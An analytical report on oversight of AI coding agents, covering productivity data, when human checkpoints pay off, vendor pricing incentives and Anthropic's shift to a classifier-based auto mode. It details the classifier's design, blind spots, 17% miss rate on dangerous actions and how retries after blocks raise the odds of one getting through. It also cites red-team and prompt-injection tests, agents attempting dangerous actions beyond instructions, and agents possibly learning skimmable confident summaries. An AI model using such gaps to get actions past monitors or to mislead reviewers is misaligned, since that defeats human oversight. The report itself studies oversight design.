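| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
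| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Developers using supervised agents changed more than eight times as many lines of code as before but published only a fifth more releases. Leaving aside lines of code, autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests more than any other measure. A pull request is the last thing an agent produces before a person has to decide whether to accept the change.

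Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. A value below 1 means the two are complements, so more code cannot make up for a shortage of reviewers. At this elasticity, unlimited output at one stage in their model multiplies the next stage's output by at most (1 − *θ*)^(−1/3), where *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output grows when its input grows by 1%. If *θ* is one half, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

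The effect shrinks a lot between code and releases, but human review may not explain all of the drop. Agents tend to write longer code for the same function, which inflates the first row, and a project may not need more releases just because its code takes less work to write. Adopters may also have been about to get busier anyway. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI and found no lasting effect on commits for one and a 23% increase for the other. That increase is well below the 109% for supervised agents but larger than those agents' effect on releases. The data cover only public projects and people who adopted the tools by the end of 2025, so newer models may have eased the bottleneck or made it worse.

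The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. This weakens the case for a company to pay for more agents. It also makes the final review the most valuable checkpoint to shorten or automate.

### When a checkpoint pays for itself

An early check can save hours of work. Suppose the agent in the earlier job of 60 one-minute steps misunderstands something at step 10 and builds everything afterwards on the mistake. With a single approval at the end, the person discovers the mistake after 68 minutes. The agent then redoes 51 steps and waits for a second approval, so the job takes 127 minutes. Approvals every five steps catch the mistake immediately, but the job still takes 165 minutes because of the waiting. With one check after step 10 and another at the end, it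 takes 85 minutes.

The earlier condition for keeping a checkpoint can now allow for reviewers who miss errors. The checkpoint is worth having when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *w*

where *e* is the probability that the agent has made an error by that point, *d* is the probability that the person detects it, *L* is the extra cost of finding it later, and *w* is the cost of the wait and the reviewer's attention. In the example, finding the mistake at the end instead of at step 10 costs 50 more minutes, and the check costs eight. If the person would certainly notice the mistake, the check pays when the chance of one is above 16%. If she would notice only half the time, the chance must be above 32%. With a one-minute reply and certain detection, 2% is enough.

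In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time, including diagnosis, correction and repeated work. They had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, once with these intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The researchers designed the study around agents that often failed at tasks with many steps, so a more reliable agent would probably need fewer checks.

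A check also saves less time when the agent is fast. If the agent takes six seconds per step, redoing those 50 steps takes five minutes, so letting it finish and start again is quicker than waiting eight minutes for a person, even if it is certain to have made a mistake. The remaining reason for a check is to prevent harm that a second attempt cannot undo, such as a false invoice reaching a customer. A company will leave out of *L* any part of that harm that falls on others.

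For regular checks on work that can be redone, an old rule from computing gives the best interval. Let *w* now be the cost of a check measured in steps of agent time, and *ε* the chance of an error at each step. With a check every *k* steps, waiting costs *w*/*k* per step, and repeating faulty stretches costs about *εk*. The total is smallest when

*k* ≈ √(*w* / *ε*)

With eight-minute replies, one-minute steps and a 1% error rate, the best interval between checks is about 28 steps. Cutting the error rate to a quarter doubles the interval, and making the agent ten times faster more than triples it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact law of this kind for AI agents. In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the law correctly predicted the best interval at every price of checking tested, although a program rather than a person did the checking.

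Better models should therefore lead to longer unattended runs, even among users who bear all the harm themselves. Longer runs alone are weak evidence that vendors or employers are providing too little oversight.

But the errors that remain may be harder to notice. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing statistical programs. The agents eliminated almost all the failures in which a program did not run or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and gave a wrong number. Better agents can therefore lower both *e* and *d*, which makes a quick glance less worthwhile, but a careful check raises *w*. Galiani and colleagues still advise researchers to check code that seems to work, since an unnoticed wrong number can end up in the published results.

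All this favours a few careful checks over many quick ones. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends placing checks where uncertainty is high, before changes that are hard to reverse, and wherever an action affects people other than the user. Some engineers Vorwerck interviewed already work roughly this way. One at Gusto, a software company, turns off auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer who runs agents overnight reads every code review Claude writes for him before it goes to another team. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their habits may not be typical.

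## How do vendors earn or lose money on long and parallel runs?

An agent uses no tokens while it waits for approval. The wait saves the vendor money if the customer pays a fixed monthly price, but reduces the vendor's sales if the customer pays by use. If the customer pays only for finished results, the vendor may lose its fee whenever the agent passes a job to a person.

### Fixed prices and metered use

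Suppose an hour of agent work costs the vendor $2 in computing, and a programmer pays $100 a month for unlimited use. If she uses 20 hours, the vendor keeps $60. If she runs two agents around the clock, they work 1,440 hours in a 30-day month and cost the vendor $2,880, so it loses $2,780 on her. The vendor needs 47 customers who each use 20 hours to cover that loss. It loses $2 on every hour beyond the fiftieth, whether it comes from a longer run or from another subagent.

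A usage limit caps the vendor's loss. If the plan allows 12 agent hours a week, even the heaviest user costs the vendor about $104 a month, and the vendor has little reason to care whether she watches the agent. Without permission prompts, she reaches the limit sooner and may then pay for a larger plan.

Under metered billing, the vendor might sell the same hour for $5 and keep $3 after computing costs. The programmer with two agents running around the clock now pays $7,200 a month, of which the vendor keeps $4,320. An agent that works for seven hours overnight earns the vendor $21, but only 25 cents if it stops for an approval after five minutes and nobody is there to give it.

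The customer's incentives are the reverse of the vendor's. On the flat-rate plan an extra hour costs her nothing, so she may run an agent on work worth 50 cents to her even though it costs the vendor $2. On a metered plan at $5 an hour, she turns down an hour of work worth $4 to her, even though it would cost the vendor only $2. Customers who switch to metering may well delegate less, even though it gives the vendor a reason to encourage long runs.

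Pricing can also affect quality, because customers cannot see how much effort went into an answer. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) warn that charging per token can reward wordy agents, while subscriptions can reward lowering quality to save computing. They cite a decline in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed it to letting the model decide how long to think and to a medium default effort setting. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret these changes as raising Anthropic's profit. That makes sense for subscribers, but the changes are weak evidence of a profit motive, because they also reduce revenue from customers who pay per token and were partly intended to speed up responses.

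### Payment for results

Several companies that sell customer-service agents charge only when the agent settles a case. Suppose the fee is 99 cents and another attempt costs 5 cents in computing. The vendor gets nothing if the agent hands the customer to a person, so it can expect to profit from trying again whenever the chance of success is above about 5%.

The business that hired the agent may want the handover much earlier. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *F* the fee, *k* the vendor's computing cost, *V* the staff cost that a success saves the business, and *H* the harm from a bad answer. The vendor gains from the attempt when

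*pF* > *k*

and the business gains when

*p*(*V* − *F*) > (1 − *p*)*H*

If a success saves the business $5 and a bad answer does it $2 of harm, the business benefits on average only when the chance of success is above one third. At a 20% chance, the vendor expects to gain 15 cents per attempt and the business expects to lose 80 cents.

This way of charging rewards autonomy more than depth. An extra subagent raises the vendor's costs but not the fee, so the vendor gains only if the subagent raises the chance of success enough to outweigh its cost.

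The contracts define success differently. The terms in the table come from Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* for Intercom's Fin agent; Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026); the consultancy Cyntexa for Salesforce's Help Agent; and Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*.

| Product | Fee | What triggers it | If a person takes over |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Intercom Fin | $0.99 for most outcomes | The customer confirms the answer or leaves without asking for more help | No fee if the customer asks for a person; $0.99 if the business planned the handover |
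| Zendesk AI agents | Varies by plan | An automated check finds the outcome complete and satisfactory | No fee |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | The agent resolves the issue from start to finish | No fee |
| Sierra | Varies by contract | The agent achieves an agreed result, such as a resolved conversation or a saved membership | Usually no fee |

Intercom charges 99 cents if Fin gives an answer and the customer leaves without replying, but nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer leaves. As a partial safeguard, Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. This doesn't prove that Intercom designed Fin to guess, but when many customers leave without replying, Intercom earns more if Fin guesses than if it asks a clarifying question.

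Intercom also promises not to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a person, but Sher describes an exception. Some businesses have Fin collect information before a transfer. If the customer asks for a person and then doesn't supply the information, the conversation still counts as resolved and Intercom charges for it.

A vendor can still earn its fee when its agent hands a case to a person. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* (2026) explains that since March 12, 2026, Intercom has earned 99 cents when a business has Fin gather the facts of, say, a disputed payment and then pass the case to staff, the same as when Fin settles the case itself. This removes Intercom's financial reason to avoid that handover. However, the business must have built the handover into a procedure in advance, and Intercom still earns nothing when Fin gives up because it cannot help.

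Zendesk takes on more of the risk. Since May 2026 its dashboard has counted "contained" resolutions, which the agent handled without human help but with no confirmation that the customer was satisfied. Zendesk charges only for "verified" resolutions. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* points out that the company could incur costs it cannot recover from clients. But Zendesk uses its own evaluation model to verify resolutions, so it also determines which ones it can charge for.

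Salesforce charges for similar agent work in several ways, which create different incentives. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation, while the Help Agent costs $2 per resolution. If an agent resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations, the first price brings in $2,000 and the second $1,200. A handover therefore loses Salesforce $2 only under per-resolution pricing. Salesforce also sells credits at half a cent each. A standard action uses 20 credits, according to Cyntexa, so Salesforce earns more when an agent takes more actions.

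Checking results more carefully would reduce the reward for bad answers, but checks cost money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment on paying an AI provider to use its best model. Under the optimal contract, the customer first checked the answer's length, which was free, and paid for a closer inspection only if the answer was short. This left the customer 14% better off than the next best simple contract did. The experiment used old models and measured text quality, so it is weak evidence about handovers, but it suggests that a buyer can get most of the benefit without inspecting everything.

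### Anthropic's dispute with its heaviest users

Flat-rate subscriptions worked well while people typed the requests. A person might send a few hundred a day, whereas a coding agent can make thousands and run overnight.

Anthropic announced weekly usage limits that took effect on August 28, 2025, on top of its existing five-hour limits. VentureBeat reported that year that the company's email to subscribers mentioned people "running Claude 24/7 in the background" and straining capacity for everyone. The email also cited shared accounts and resold access. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 5% of users, who could buy more usage at metered rates.

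Most users of the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, the cheaper model at the time, and 24 to 40 hours with Opus 4. Since a week has 168 hours, one Sonnet agent could run nonstop and stay within the limit, and only people running several agents were likely to reach it. A single Opus agent running nonstop would reach its limit in a day or two.

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and stopped subscriptions from covering outside harnesses such as OpenClaw, a free tool that runs agents continuously. Users could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, but had to pay by use. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and its metered service.

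A weekly limit already capped each subscriber's use through any harness. But Anthropic had said that most users would not notice the limits, and a fixed price may depend on most people staying well below them. If many subscribers reach the limit through an outside tool, the vendor can lose money even though nobody breaks the rules. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI, suspected another motive. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reports his accusation that Anthropic copied popular features and then locked out the open-source tools. Cherny's explanation, which gave priority to Anthropic's products, is compatible with both motives.

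On May 13 Anthropic offered a compromise. Subscribers could use outside harnesses again, but from June 15 this use would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, charged at metered prices. The credit would also cover scripts that ran Claude Code unattended. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that connects to various agents, called this a major cost increase for heavy users. It estimated that, at metered prices, their agent use had been worth 15 to 30 times what they paid for their subscriptions, so a $200 plan could provide $3,000 to $6,000 of use. Zed did not explain its estimate, and metered prices include Anthropic's margin, so the company's loss would have been smaller than those figures suggest.

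Anthropic's plan to move unattended work to metered billing has not taken effect so far. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) announced a pause on June 15, so subscriptions continued to cover scripts and outside apps within the ordinary limits. In October Anthropic also gave subscribers on some plans a monthly credit for metered services, while keeping their flat-rate use.

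### GitHub stops charging by the request

GitHub had a similar problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. It charged by "premium requests", so customers paid the same for each message regardless of how much work followed. Someone with few requests left had good reason to ask for a whole project in a single message. The pricing therefore encouraged long turns, and GitHub paid for the extra work.

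In April 2026, GitHub paused new sign-ups for its individual Copilot plans, lowered usage limits and removed Anthropic's expensive Opus models from the cheapest paid plan. *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* explained that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the monthly price, and that GitHub had introduced weekly limits because of long, parallel runs. It advised users close to a limit to "reduce parallel workflows" and to use the command that starts several subagents only sparingly. Because unattended work had become too expensive, GitHub also promoted a human checkpoint by recommending plan mode, in which the agent presents a plan before it starts work.

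About a week later, GitHub (2026) announced that all Copilot plans would move to metered billing on June 1. GitHub said this was because a quick chat question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and it had absorbed much of the extra cost of the longer sessions. A $10 plan would now include $10 of credits, which customers spend on tokens at each model's published price. Customers who ran out of credits would no longer be able to continue on a cheaper model and would have to buy more credits or stop. Employers could set spending caps.

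GitHub promised to loosen its usage limits once metering began, and said that metering would reduce "the need to gate heavy users". This comes close to admitting that fixed prices had limited how much agents could run. Metering moved the cost of heavy use to customers. *Combien coûte l'IA ?*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes developers who used up a month's credits within hours. Reports like these come from the people with the most reason to complain, and don't show what a typical user paid.

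By late August, Copilot had a $100 plan with $200 of credits, "built for sustained, high-volume agent workflows" according to ChangeRadar's price tracker, *GitHub Copilot* (2026). Four months earlier, GitHub had been telling people to run fewer agents in parallel. But new individual sign-ups were still on hold at that point in August, so metering had not removed every restriction.

In *Upcoming changes to GitHub Copilot policies and billing*, GitHub (2026) also announced that from late September at the earliest it would merge its cloud agent with Copilot's chat and switch the combined product on by default. A business that opted out would lose Copilot on GitHub's website and mobile app. Automatic code reviews would move by default from "Lite" to "Balanced" effort, which probably uses more credits. One would expect both changes from a company that now earns money on use, but GitHub said it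 wanted a consistent product. A more thorough review can also catch more of an agent's mistakes.

### When vendors hold agents back

Anthropic and GitHub limited long runs when they lacked computing capacity or had sold the work at a fixed price. Vendors therefore do not always want more autonomy.

Scarcity also changes the cost of an unattended run. When a vendor's machines are full, each hour a subscriber uses is an hour the vendor could have sold to a metered customer. In the earlier example, that hour costs the vendor the $5 it could have charged, instead of the $2 it spends on computing. When machines are idle, the extra cost may be little more than electricity. A vendor could reasonably discourage overnight agents during a shortage and promote them a year later, even if their safety hasn't changed.

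Claude Code's auto mode is the default on most subscription plans but not for customers who pay by use, so token sales don't explain the default settings either. If Anthropic had removed permission prompts mainly to sell tokens, it would have started with the customers who pay by use. Weekly limits cap what a subscriber can cost, which helps explain why Anthropic could afford to start with subscribers instead. It may also have expected individual programmers to value convenience and companies to be more cautious.

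### Selling your own model or someone else's

A flat-rate plan is riskier for a reseller, which buys its models from another company, than for the model's developer. Take again an hour that costs $2 in computing and sells for $5. If a flat-rate plan covers that hour, the developer loses $2, while a reseller that pays the full metered price loses $5. If the customer pays $5 for the hour, the developer earns $3 and the reseller earns nothing unless it gets a discount or adds its own charge.

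Copilot offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the developers' published prices, so GitHub's margin depends on its agreements with them. A reseller can protect its margin by steering customers to cheaper models. GitHub did this in April when it removed Opus from the cheapest paid plan and restricted users who had reached their weekly limit to a model that Copilot selected.

Some harness makers pay for no tokens. OpenClaw's users bring their own Claude access, so its developers pay nothing when an agent runs all night. Zed is partly in this position. It sells access to models, but it also told customers how to keep using their Claude subscriptions in its editor by running Anthropic's own program there. A harness maker can therefore compete on long unattended runs while another company pays for the computing, which gives the model developer a reason to favour its own harness.

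### Competition for the heaviest users

Vendors that limit usage risk losing the customers who use agents most. When Anthropic announced the separate credit in May, many replies were hostile and some users claimed to be moving to OpenAI's Codex. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered new business customers two months of free Codex use. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's plans to go public and a possible price war with OpenAI contributed to the reversal in June. Anthropic said only that it wanted the plan to better match how people used Claude.

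Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave subscribers 50% more weekly use from May 13, the day the company announced the credit for outside harnesses. Anthropic thus loosened limits on long runs in its own harness while proposing to charge more for them in others. This is easier to explain as competition for users than as a shortage of computing capacity alone.

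Capacity was still a concern for Anthropic. In August it extended its 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits for the fourth time. Vonk (2026) notes in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* that the company hoped to make the increase permanent but warned of tight capacity in the coming weeks. The permanent increase turned out to be 25%. In its announcement, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the new limits were 17% lower than those subscribers had at the time.

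At the end of October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). A five-hour limit can stop an overnight run halfway, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention users who complain that limits waste their tokens on unfinished work. Without the limit, a subscriber can use much of the week's allowance in one long run. The weekly limit stayed the same, so Anthropic gave its best-paying subscribers more autonomy without promising them more computing in total.

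### What revenue figures reveal

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. That was 1,127% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026), which implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The company told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis, which excludes some costs, but it also reported an operating loss of $567 million.

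Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier. The company had 11,900 customers each paying over $100,000 a year, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item.

These totals cover the whole company and do not separate Claude Code from chat, or subscriptions from metered use. They also give no figure for unattended runs or subagents. The growth is consistent with strong demand for agents, but it does not show how much of Anthropic's income depends on long or parallel work. The totals also do not show whether the flat-rate plans lose money, because that depends on how much the heaviest subscribers cost to serve.

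Anthropic's commitments may be a better guide to its future incentives. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, or eleven years of revenue at October's rate. Nearly all of this is for computing, and about half is due by the end of 2030. Once a company has committed to pay for machines, they cost almost as much when idle as when in use. If the new capacity ends the computing shortage, Anthropic will need customers to use far more computing than they do now, and agents that run day and night without waiting for people are one way to sell it.

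## Which human checkpoints have vendors removed, and what replaced them?

An agent may have to wait for a person before it starts a run, before it takes a particular action, when it has a question, or when it hands over finished work. During 2026, vendors of coding agents made most of these waits optional, and Anthropic turned the most frequent one off by default. Of the four checkpoints, review of finished work remains the most intact.

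### Runs that start themselves and keep going

Always-on agents can start without a message from a person. According to Anthropic's guide of November 13, such an agent wakes when an event reaches its inbox, does its work, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Because nobody has to decide to start each run, a person may first learn of one when it is finished.

Coding tools gained similar features in August, according to *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (Moore, 2026). Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, let its cloud agents wake in response to activity in a chat thread or pull request. A Cursor agent that opens a pull request now monitors it, fixes failed tests and answers comments from bots without a new instruction. The table lists this with other changes, several of them from Anthropic's (2026) dated changelog for Claude Code.

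| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Source |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| August 15–21 | Anthropic | A paused goal checks in by itself after thirty minutes; one session can ask another to report when it falls idle | Moore |
| August 19 | Cursor | Cloud agents wake on events or a schedule; subagents get their own virtual machines; a new command holds a goal until the agent meets it | Moore |
| Late September at the earliest | GitHub | Copilot's cloud agent and chat become one product, on by default | GitHub |
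| September 30 | Anthropic | In the VS Code editor, the Stop button ends only the current turn, and background agents carry on | Anthropic |
| October 5 | Anthropic | Background sessions waiting for a timer keep running through software updates | Anthropic |
| November 9 | Anthropic | A desktop session can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions, up from 10, before it waits for the user to type | Anthropic |

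Moore reports that Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic all extended unattended runs in the same week of August. Cursor's and Anthropic's features resemble each other, and Cursor was adding a goal command that Claude Code already had, but the timing is weak evidence that one company was responding to another. Anthropic put out five versions of Claude Code in four days that week, and companies that release this often will sometimes launch similar features in the same week by chance.

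Moore also notes that Codex, Copilot and Claude Code added controls over which projects an agent may trust. A person can usually make that choice before the work begins, so it does not interrupt a long run.

A permission prompt that interrupts a run is harder to keep. On November 3, Claude Code began asking for permission before a web request or shell command sent the user's account email address over the network. Anthropic then added a setting that makes any action that would have waited for approval fail, so the agent can continue its turn. This setting lengthens runs without giving the agent new authority. On November 9, Anthropic replaced the email prompt with an automatic refusal that covers far fewer commands, so that "scheduled runs no longer stop at its prompt".

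Some changes restored or added human checkpoints. For a time, Claude's questions to users in Claude Code timed out by default, and it continued without an answer. Anthropic later made this timeout opt-in, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, a copy of release notes from the early summer. In October, several more shell commands began to require approval.

### How auto mode became the default

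Permission prompts were the most frequent human checkpoint. Anthropic says developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to them. Claude Code's auto mode, which gives those decisions to a classifier, began in March 2026 as an opt-in research preview, at first only on the Team plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published on March 25, called it a safer way to skip permissions. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) extended auto mode to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

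On August 7 Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on August 14 that the change had taken effect. Enterprise and pay-by-use customers stayed in Manual mode unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change.

Customers who pay by use were switched to auto mode five to seven weeks after subscribers. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the starting mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a post on a personal blog, dates version 2.1.278 to September 19, and Anthropic had released version 2.1.288 by October 3, so the switch came between those dates. So short a delay is weak evidence either way on whether Anthropic removed the prompts to sell more tokens, though switching subscribers first had counted against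 that motive.

Anthropic then extended auto mode beyond programming. On October 22 it said that, from the following week, most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the same change took effect in their organisations.

As of December, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode unless a user or administrator has chosen another mode, the software is out of date, or the model is too old to support auto mode. Scripted runs through third-party cloud services still start in Manual mode.

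Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the tokens the classifier uses in its checks, starting August 7. The blog post reports that the charge ended for Enterprise and metered customers on September 19. Dropping it gives up some token revenue but removes a reason to stay in Manual mode. Anthropic's announcement says that auto mode makes its newest models "more practical to leave running for hours", and metered customers still pay for the agent's own tokens during those hours.

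### How the classifier decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without a check, because programmers can undo such edits. In the billing repair, Claude could rewrite all 400 files without a check. A command that contacted the payment server would go to the classifier.

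Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works in two stages. A fast filter first decides, with a single token, whether to block an action, and it leans towards blocking. If it chooses to block, the model reviews the same material and reasons before making the final decision. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%, or about one in 250.

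The second stage makes auto mode less annoying but less safe. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous beyond the user's instructions. The filter missed 6.6% of them and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The figures date from March, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and added rules.

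The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for an action's approval, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans incoming material and warns the agent if it looks like prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The restriction also hides useful evidence from the classifier. If the agent wants to cancel a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

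If the programmer says "don't deploy until I've looked", the classifier treats that as a reason to block deployment, but the instruction can be lost in a long session. The classifier finds it by rereading the conversation at every check, and the harness may drop the message when it condenses the conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead. Users also need a fixed rule to protect particular files, since the classifier doesn't review ordinary edits inside the project. Without one, keeping the tax module unchanged would depend on Claude remembering the programmer's request.

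Subagents need extra checks because they receive their orders from the orchestrator, and those orders would look like user requests to a classifier watching only the subagent. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it is still clear that the task came from another agent. It then checks each of the subagent's actions and reviews the full record at the end. If that final review finds a problem, Claude Code still sends the subagent's report to the orchestrator but attaches a warning.

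When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of harmless work would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked actions.

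In March, a scripted run with nobody to ask ended when it reached either limit. Anthropic described the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. By late November, the company had removed them for these runs. The blocked action still does not happen, but the agent carries on and can keep trying. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions at random, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through in three attempts, and an 84% chance in ten. Repeated attempts at the same action tend to get the same verdict, so the real risk rises more slowly than this with each attempt.

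Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions clearly call for it. A classifier can replace a person's judgment about whether a command is dangerous, but it can't answer a question about what that person wants.

The final review is better protected. By default, the classifier stops Claude from approving its own pull request, merging one that no person has approved, or disabling the automated tests. Moore describes a similar division of labour at Asana, which makes project-management software. Up to four Codex agents spent two weeks rewriting old tests from a five-sentence instruction, while an engineer checked on them twice a day and reviewed every change before it was merged.

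### Anthropic's evidence that the prompts had failed

Anthropic justifies the change mainly by arguing that few people read the prompts. Users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% the company reported in March, but the approval rate alone can't show whether people had stopped reading.

Many users had also chosen to see fewer approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses nearly all checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Most of the rules Anthropic describes cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

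To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

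The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught six, so requiring both checks would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The earlier invented example, in which a checkpoint cost 20 cents and was worth a dollar, assumed that the reviewer always noticed the danger. If she notices it 13.6% of the time, the checkpoint is worth about 14 cents, less than it costs, and after fifty prompts it is worth 5 cents. An automated check that catches the danger 89% of the time is worth 89 cents.

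A vendor with an interest in longer runs designed this comparison, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer handling her own company's invoices might read prompts more carefully, although months of them might also have made her less attentive than a tester. The study compares auto mode with approving prompts out of habit. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems themselves.

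Its data from real use have a different weakness, because they cover only sessions that safety systems had flagged. Anthropic took flagged sessions from May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't show which mode had more serious harm across all sessions, because the two modes may have been flagged at different rates. If the systems had flagged one in 100 manual sessions and one in 30 auto-mode sessions, for example, the overall rate of serious harm would have been higher in auto mode, at 0.08% against 0.063%. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

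Two outside companies attacked the system on Anthropic's behalf. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in the retest, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known attacks.

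Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the checks bypassed, so the test could hardly measure what auto mode's classifier added. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% in a permission mode named Auto-review. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date. Like auto mode, Auto-review is an alternative to approval by the user, and OpenAI had it by mid-July, a month before Anthropic changed its default.

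Anthropic also reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, the people using it submit about 25% more pull requests. These users may already have been more productive or had more work that suited auto mode, and a pull request is only a proposed change. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If approvals had taken up most of the working time, such a large change should have raised output by far more than 25%. Probably many prompts took only a moment to approve, or the delay moved to the review of the finished code.

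### The case for better checkpoints

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people approve agents' actions too readily because vendors have designed oversight badly, and that the remedy is to design it better. They argue that the user has to do her own work while supervising the agent. To judge a command properly, she must keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and its current state, but the interface gives her little help. When most decisions are routine, she falls back on quick judgments and finds it hard to switch to careful thought in the middle of a task.

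Long use makes this worse, because people who hand over a task gradually lose the skill they need to check it. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. They also suspect a feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of success, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which lead people to approve even more carelessly.

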